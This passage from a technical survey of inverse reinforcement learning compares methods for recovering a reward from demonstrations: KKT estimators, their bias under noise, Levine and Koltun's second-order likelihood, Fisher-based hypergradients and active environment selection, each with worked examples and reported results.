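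In the next experiment, the goal moved to a random place in the same room, and the agent learned from a mixture of the recovered reward and the original kind of reward for the new goal. Learning was fastest with a weight of 0.8 on the recovered reward, while the reward from maximum entropy did not help. This is some evidence of transfer, but the dynamics stayed the same and the recovered reward could still guide the agent to the correct room. The agent also received the true reward for the new task, so the test does not show that the recovered reward would be enough on its own.

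The second experiment used Car on the Hill again, this time with two handmade options, one for gaining speed and one for driving to the top. With 20 demonstrations per option, the agent again learned faster with the recovered reward than with the true one, and it found the optimal policy in one iteration when the expert was noise-free. CR-IRL had already matched the expert in one iteration without options, but Hwang and colleagues left it out of both comparisons, so their results do not show whether options improve the recovered reward.

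## Gradient and curvature combined in a likelihood

CR-IRL has no model of the expert's errors, so the data do not determine how sharp its recovered reward should be. A likelihood scores each reward by how probable it makes the expert's actions, which depends on both the reward's slope and its curvature at those actions. The approach comes from inverse optimal control, the control theorists' name for recovering a cost function from observed decisions. Some methods in that field use only the slope, and their failures help explain why the score should include curvature.

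### A zero gradient with constraints

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the first-order condition to optimal decisions on a boundary, where the gradient need not be zero. Suppose an agent chooses $x$ to minimise a cost $f(x)$ subject to constraints $g_i(x)\le0$. The conditions require multipliers $\lambda_i$ such that

$$\nabla f(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(x)=0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(x)=0,\qquad g_i(x)\le0.$$

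The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the lowest possible cost would fall if constraint $i$ were slightly looser. It must be zero for any constraint that does not bind.

At a boundary, the KKT conditions can distinguish a reward from its opposite. For example, if an expert chooses the better of two actions with probability $p=1$, the objective to minimize is $-p$ and the binding constraint is $p\le1$. The stationarity condition is then $-1+\lambda=0$, which $\lambda=1$ satisfies. If the rewards of the two actions were swapped, the objective would be $p$ and the condition would require $\lambda=-1$, which violates $\lambda\ge0$.

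In 2011, Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, turned these conditions into an estimator. They write the cost as a weighted sum of known functions and look for the weights and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the conditions at every observed decision $x_k$. With a squared penalty, the problem is

$$\min_{\omega,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \sum_k\Big(\Big\|\nabla f_\omega(x_k)+\sum_i\lambda_{ki}\nabla g_i(x_k)\Big\|^2+\sum_i\big(\lambda_{ki}\,g_i(x_k)\big)^2\Big).$$

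This is convex because the quantities inside the squares are linear in the weights and multipliers. The derivatives are with respect to the decision itself, so the analyst does not need to fit a policy first.

Keshavarz and colleagues allow only convex costs, so their estimator does not have to test curvature. For convex costs, the KKT conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, given a standard regularity condition on the constraints. Non-negative weights on convex basis functions are enough to make the cost convex. The reward $(a-0.5)^2$, which made the two-target expert's mean the worst possible, corresponds to a concave cost, so the restriction would exclude it. If the true cost is not convex, the method can only return a convex approximation.

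Constant costs still satisfy the conditions at every feasible decision. Keshavarz and colleagues exclude them by including a known term in the cost and fixing its weight. In their consumer example, the known term is the price paid, and the unknown term is how much the consumer values the goods. They simulated 200 purchases of five products and fitted a quadratic utility, although the true utility was a sum of square roots. The relative error was 5.4% on the training data and 6% on new data.

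### What noise does to the KKT estimator

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, ask whether such an estimator finds the true parameter with unlimited data. They assume that the cost and constraints are continuous and convex in the decision, and that the permitted parameters form a convex set. Each observation is an optimal decision plus independent noise with mean zero and finite variance. The parameter must also be identifiable, meaning that any other value would change the optimal decision in situations that actually occur. Finally, the optimal decision must almost always be unique.

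They state that the KKT estimator is inconsistent under these conditions, meaning that it does not converge to the true parameter. Their proof is a single counterexample, which shows that the conditions do not guarantee consistency. The estimator can still be consistent in particular problems.

In the counterexample, an agent chooses $x$ between 0 and 10 to minimise $x^2-(\theta+u)x$. The input $u$ is known and equals 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the true $\theta$ is 10. The optimal decision is 5 when $u=0$ and 10, the upper limit, when $u=20$. Each recorded decision is 1 above or 1 below the optimal one. As the amount of data grows, the KKT estimate of $\theta$ tends to 6.59.

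The decisions at the limit cause the whole error, since the observations with $u=0$ alone would give an estimate of exactly 10. When $u=20$, the agent chooses 10 for every permitted $\theta$, so these observations contain no information about $\theta$. But noise moves the recorded decisions to 9 and 11, where a positive multiplier no longer satisfies $\lambda g=0$. For $\theta$ above 2, the squared residuals of these two observations add up to $\theta^2+4$, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

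Aswani and colleagues write that the problem is most apparent when there are constraints, but noise can bias the estimate without any. Take the two-target cost $(a-1)^2+w(a+1)^2$, with the first weight fixed at 1 as Keshavarz and colleagues suggest. An expert whose best action is 0.5 has $w=\tfrac13$. If her recorded actions vary around 0.5 with variance $v$, the average squared slope is proportional to

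$$(1.5w-0.5)^2+v(1+w)^2.$$

The last term is the noise variance times a quantity proportional to the squared curvature, so a flatter cost makes this term smaller. With $v=0.25$ the minimum is at $w=0.2$, no matter how many actions the analyst records. GIRL avoids this bias by averaging the slopes before squaring them, so its estimate converges to $\tfrac13$.

Aswani and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between the recorded decisions and the decisions that would be optimal under the candidate parameter. They prove that this method is consistent under further regularity conditions. However, it reintroduces the need to solve the forward problem, and they prove that the resulting optimisation is NP-hard.

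In one of their tests, an agent divided a budget of 1 among eleven uses. The ten unknown parameters all equalled 1, and the estimators had to choose values between 0.5 and 2. With 1,000 observations, the KKT estimator's error was 1.5811, which is the distance from the true parameters to the point where all ten equal 0.5, so it had apparently set every parameter to the lower limit. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation for each use as large as the entire budget. On real thermostat settings from a building at Berkeley, the squared prediction error was 2.22 for the KKT estimator and 1.31 for their own.

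### A likelihood from a second-order expansion

The paper *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, by Levine and Koltun, adds a model of the expert's errors. It assumes deterministic dynamics, so the starting state and the sequence of actions $a$ determine the whole trajectory and its total reward $r(a)$. The expert chooses a sequence with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)}$:

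$$P(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde a)}\,d\tilde a}.$$

The integral covers every possible sequence of actions, and computing it exactly is a version of the forward problem. Levine and Koltun avoid this by expanding the total reward around the demonstration:

$$r(a+\Delta)\approx r(a)+g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta.$$

Here $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the total reward with respect to the actions, not the policy parameters. The factor $e^{r(a)}$ cancels, and completing the square in the remaining exponent gives

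$$g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=\tfrac12(\Delta+H^{-1}g)^{\top}H(\Delta+H^{-1}g)-\tfrac12g^{\top}H^{-1}g.$$

If all eigenvalues of $H$ are negative, the integral is that of a Gaussian. With $n$ action variables, the result is

$$\log P(a)\approx\tfrac12g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac n2\log2\pi,$$

where $|-H|$ is the determinant of $-H$.

The gradient term measures how much reward the expert missed. A step of $-H^{-1}g$ would take her to the top of the quadratic approximation and raise the total reward by $-\tfrac12g^{\top}H^{-1}g$. A nonzero gradient lowers the log-likelihood by this amount. (Σ-GIRL also weights the gradient by an inverse matrix, but its matrix measures estimation error.) The determinant term is larger for sharp peaks, because a sharp peak concentrates the probability on sequences close to the best one. Raising the curvature increases this term, but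 it also increases the reward lost for the same deviation from the peak.

### How the spread of the actions sets the curvature

Consider a single action with the reward $-\tfrac k2(a-m)^2$, which has its peak at $m$ and curvature $k$. The gradient is $-k(a-m)$ and the Hessian is $-k$, so the log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac k2(a-m)^2+\tfrac12\log k-\tfrac12\log2\pi.$$

This is the logarithm of a normal density with mean $m$ and variance $1/k$. The expansion is exact for a quadratic reward. Given several recorded actions with variance $s^2$, the likelihood is highest when $m$ is their mean. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $k$ is then proportional to $1/k - s^2$, so the likelihood is highest at $k = 1/s^2$.

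Suppose the recorded actions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which have mean 0.5 and variance 0.08. The table compares three curvatures for a reward that peaks at 0.5.

| Curvature $k$ | Average squared slope | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | $-0.96$ |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | $-0.16$ |
| 100 | 800 | $-2.62$ |

Minimising the squared slope favours the flattest reward. Choosing the sharpest reward under a limit of $k\le100$ gives $k=100$, regardless of the spread of the actions. An expert with that reward would produce actions with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the recorded actions have a standard deviation of 0.28. Maximising the likelihood gives $k=12.5$, the only curvature that matches the observed spread.

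This result depends on the assumed source of the spread. If a faulty sensor caused the spread, the likelihood would still give 12.5, even though the expert might care much more about precision. The model also fixes the unit of reward, since multiplying the reward by 10 makes the predicted variance ten times smaller.

Knowing $k$ and $m$ may not be enough to determine the feature weights. In the two-target example with the third feature $(a-0.5)^2$, suppose the actions have mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The weights $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$ and $(1.5,\,0.5,\,1)$ both produce a peak at 0.5 with curvature 2, so their likelihoods are equal. The likelihood rules out the flat and inverted rewards that GIRL allowed, but it does not determine whether the expert's reward includes the third feature.

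The likelihood removes the dependence on units that affected the trace criterion. If $D$ is the matrix of a linear change of variables, $g$ becomes $D^{\top}g$ and $H$ becomes $D^{\top}HD$. The gradient term stays the same, and the determinant term changes by the same constant for every reward. The Hessians $\mathrm{diag}(-4,-1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(-1,-3)$ from the earlier example have determinants 4 and 3. Rescaling the second variable by 2 changes these to 16 and 12, which leaves their ratio unchanged, although the same rescaling reversed the order of the traces.

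### Where the approximation fails

For rewards that are not quadratic, the approximation can be biased even with unlimited data. One example is the reward $-\tfrac k4a^4$, which has a flat top at zero. At an action $a$ the gradient is $-ka^3$ and the Hessian is $-3ka^2$, so the part of the approximate log-likelihood that depends on $k$ is $-\tfrac k6a^4+\tfrac12\log k$. Its average over the actions is highest when $k$ is 3 divided by the average of $a^4$. If the true value of $k$ is $k_0$, the average of $a^4$ under the true model is $1/k_0$, so the estimate converges to $3k_0$.

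The formula also requires all the eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ to be negative. Levine and Koltun note that the logarithm is undefined when the determinant of $-H$ is not positive, which they describe as a demonstration that lies in a valley of the reward. But a positive determinant does not guarantee that all the eigenvalues are negative. For example, at a two-dimensional minimum with $H=\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, $|-H|=4$, so the formula gives a finite score to a reward that the expert minimises.

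The algorithm therefore starts from a reward for which every demonstration lies on a peak. It adds an artificial feature with zero gradient and Hessian $-I$, and doubles its weight until all the Hessians are negative definite. With $H=\mathrm{diag}(-1,3)$, for instance, weights of 1 and 2 are too small, but a weight of 4 gives $\mathrm{diag}(-5,-1)$. The algorithm then gradually reduces the weight to zero while it fits the other features. If an eigenvalue approaches zero along the way, the determinant term usually falls without limit. This makes the search less likely to cross into saddles and minima, although large steps could still jump across.

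### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

The likelihood uses the reward only near the demonstrations, so it doesn't require the expert to have found the best trajectory overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. As with the quartic reward, this local view suits an expert who improved in small steps, but it discards information if the expert compared all the alternatives.

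They tested this in a navigation task on a plane, with a reward peak in the centre and four pits around it. They produced locally optimal demonstrations by improving random action sequences until no small change helped. They judged each recovered reward by computing its globally optimal paths from 32 new starting points and measuring how much true reward those paths lost. With enough local demonstrations, their method recovered a reward that led to the correct policy. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the full integral on a grid, failed to do so with any number of demonstrations, and part of its error came from the grid.

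The method also scaled to simulated robot arms with many joints, while the grid became impractical beyond two joints. The amount of matrix computation normally grows with the cube of the trajectory's length, but treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration makes it grow in proportion to the length.

Human driving was a harder test because the true reward was unknown. Levine and Koltun used 13-second demonstrations in a simulator to learn separate rewards for aggressive, evasive and tailgating driving. With the aggressive reward, the car averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the human in held-out demonstrations. The tailgating reward matched the human's speed less accurately, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h, but it kept the car close behind others most of the time.

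### Curvature as the policy's response to the reward

Sevriukov and colleagues use curvature to calculate how the best policy changes when the reward changes, although curvature cannot rank rewards for a policy trained with an entropy bonus.

Let $\theta^*(\omega)$ be the best policy for weights $\omega$. The gradient of $J_\alpha$ is zero there for every $\omega$, so its derivative with respect to $\omega$ along this path of solutions is zero too. For a linear reward with gradient matrix $M$, this gives

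$$\nabla^2_\theta J_\alpha\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}+M=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}=(\alpha F)^{-1}M.$$

The second equation uses the result that the Hessian equals $-\alpha F$. The outer problem minimises $L$, the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. By the chain rule, the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights, called the hypergradient, is $M^{\top}(\alpha F)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$.

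Suppose the expert chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time, and the only feature equals 1 for that action. At $\omega=0$, the best policy chooses each action half the time, so $M$ and $F$ are both 0.25. The gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is $0.5-0.9=-0.4$. With $\alpha=1$, the hypergradient is also $-0.4$, and a descent step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.4 and the probability of the first action to 0.60. Further steps bring the weight to $\log9\approx2.2$, where the policy matches the expert.

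In practice, the algorithm solves the inner problem only approximately, estimates $F$ from samples and adds a multiple of the identity before inverting it. The final outer loss depended strongly on this multiple, averaging 185 with a multiple of 1, 533 with 0.001 and 699 with 100.

The main comparison gave each method 24 hours and then trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The baseline, ML-IRL, alternates one policy improvement with one reward update and does not invert a matrix. All methods reached the maximum return on the pole-balancing task. The table shows the results on a linear-quadratic regulator, where the expert's return was $-23.2$. The last column gives the rank correlation between the recovered and true returns of a set of trajectories.

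| Method | True return of the new policy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL | $-25.4$ | 0.908 |
| Full Fisher matrix | $-36.8$ | 0.953 |
| Sketched Fisher matrix | $-28.6$ | 0.972 |

The Fisher methods ordered trajectories more accurately but produced slightly worse policies. Each of their reward updates took roughly 1,000 seconds, against 54 for ML-IRL, so they made far fewer updates in the same time. Sevriukov and colleagues give an entropy bonus to the policy that the algorithm trains. They do not assume that the expert receives one, and treat her actions as data to fit.

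### Curvature as information about the reward

Villin and colleagues choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus whose size the analyst knows. Let $V_P(\omega)$ be the highest value the expert can achieve in environment $P$, including the bonus. Its gradient with respect to the reward weights is the vector of total feature values she can expect to collect. Its Hessian $\mathcal H_P$ therefore measures how much these totals change when the weights change.

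The method sums the Hessians of the environments used so far into a matrix $\mathcal H$ and scores each candidate by the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal H^{-1/2}\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H^{-1/2}$. Suppose $\mathcal H=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and two candidate environments have Hessians $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, which give scores of 0.2 and 1. The method selects the second environment, even though its curvature is smaller, because that curvature lies in the direction about which the least is known. The experiments used a related score based on the determinant.

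The method needs its initial cycle through the environments because the Hessians depend on the unknown weights. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss from using the recovered reward in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. A new environment can add a loss that no amount of data removes, if it depends on parts of the reward that none of the others reveal.

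The experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the available environments differed to varying degrees, this loss was 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for cycling through the environments throughout and 0.244 for a single fixed environment. When the environments were all about equally different, active selection hardly improved on cycling, with a loss of 0.029 compared with 0.032.

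Skipping the warm-up worked even better in the first of these tests, with a loss of 0.126. In a set of 100 mazes, the version without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations is therefore based on a version that the guarantee does not cover. The simulated experts also followed the assumed model exactly. If the value used for the bonus is wrong, the bound includes a further error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

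The method often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, an expert with an entropy bonus wanders at random if all the squares she can reach are equally rewarding, and otherwise favours some of them. Random wandering therefore shows that those squares have equal reward, which demonstrations in a solvable maze may leave uncertain.
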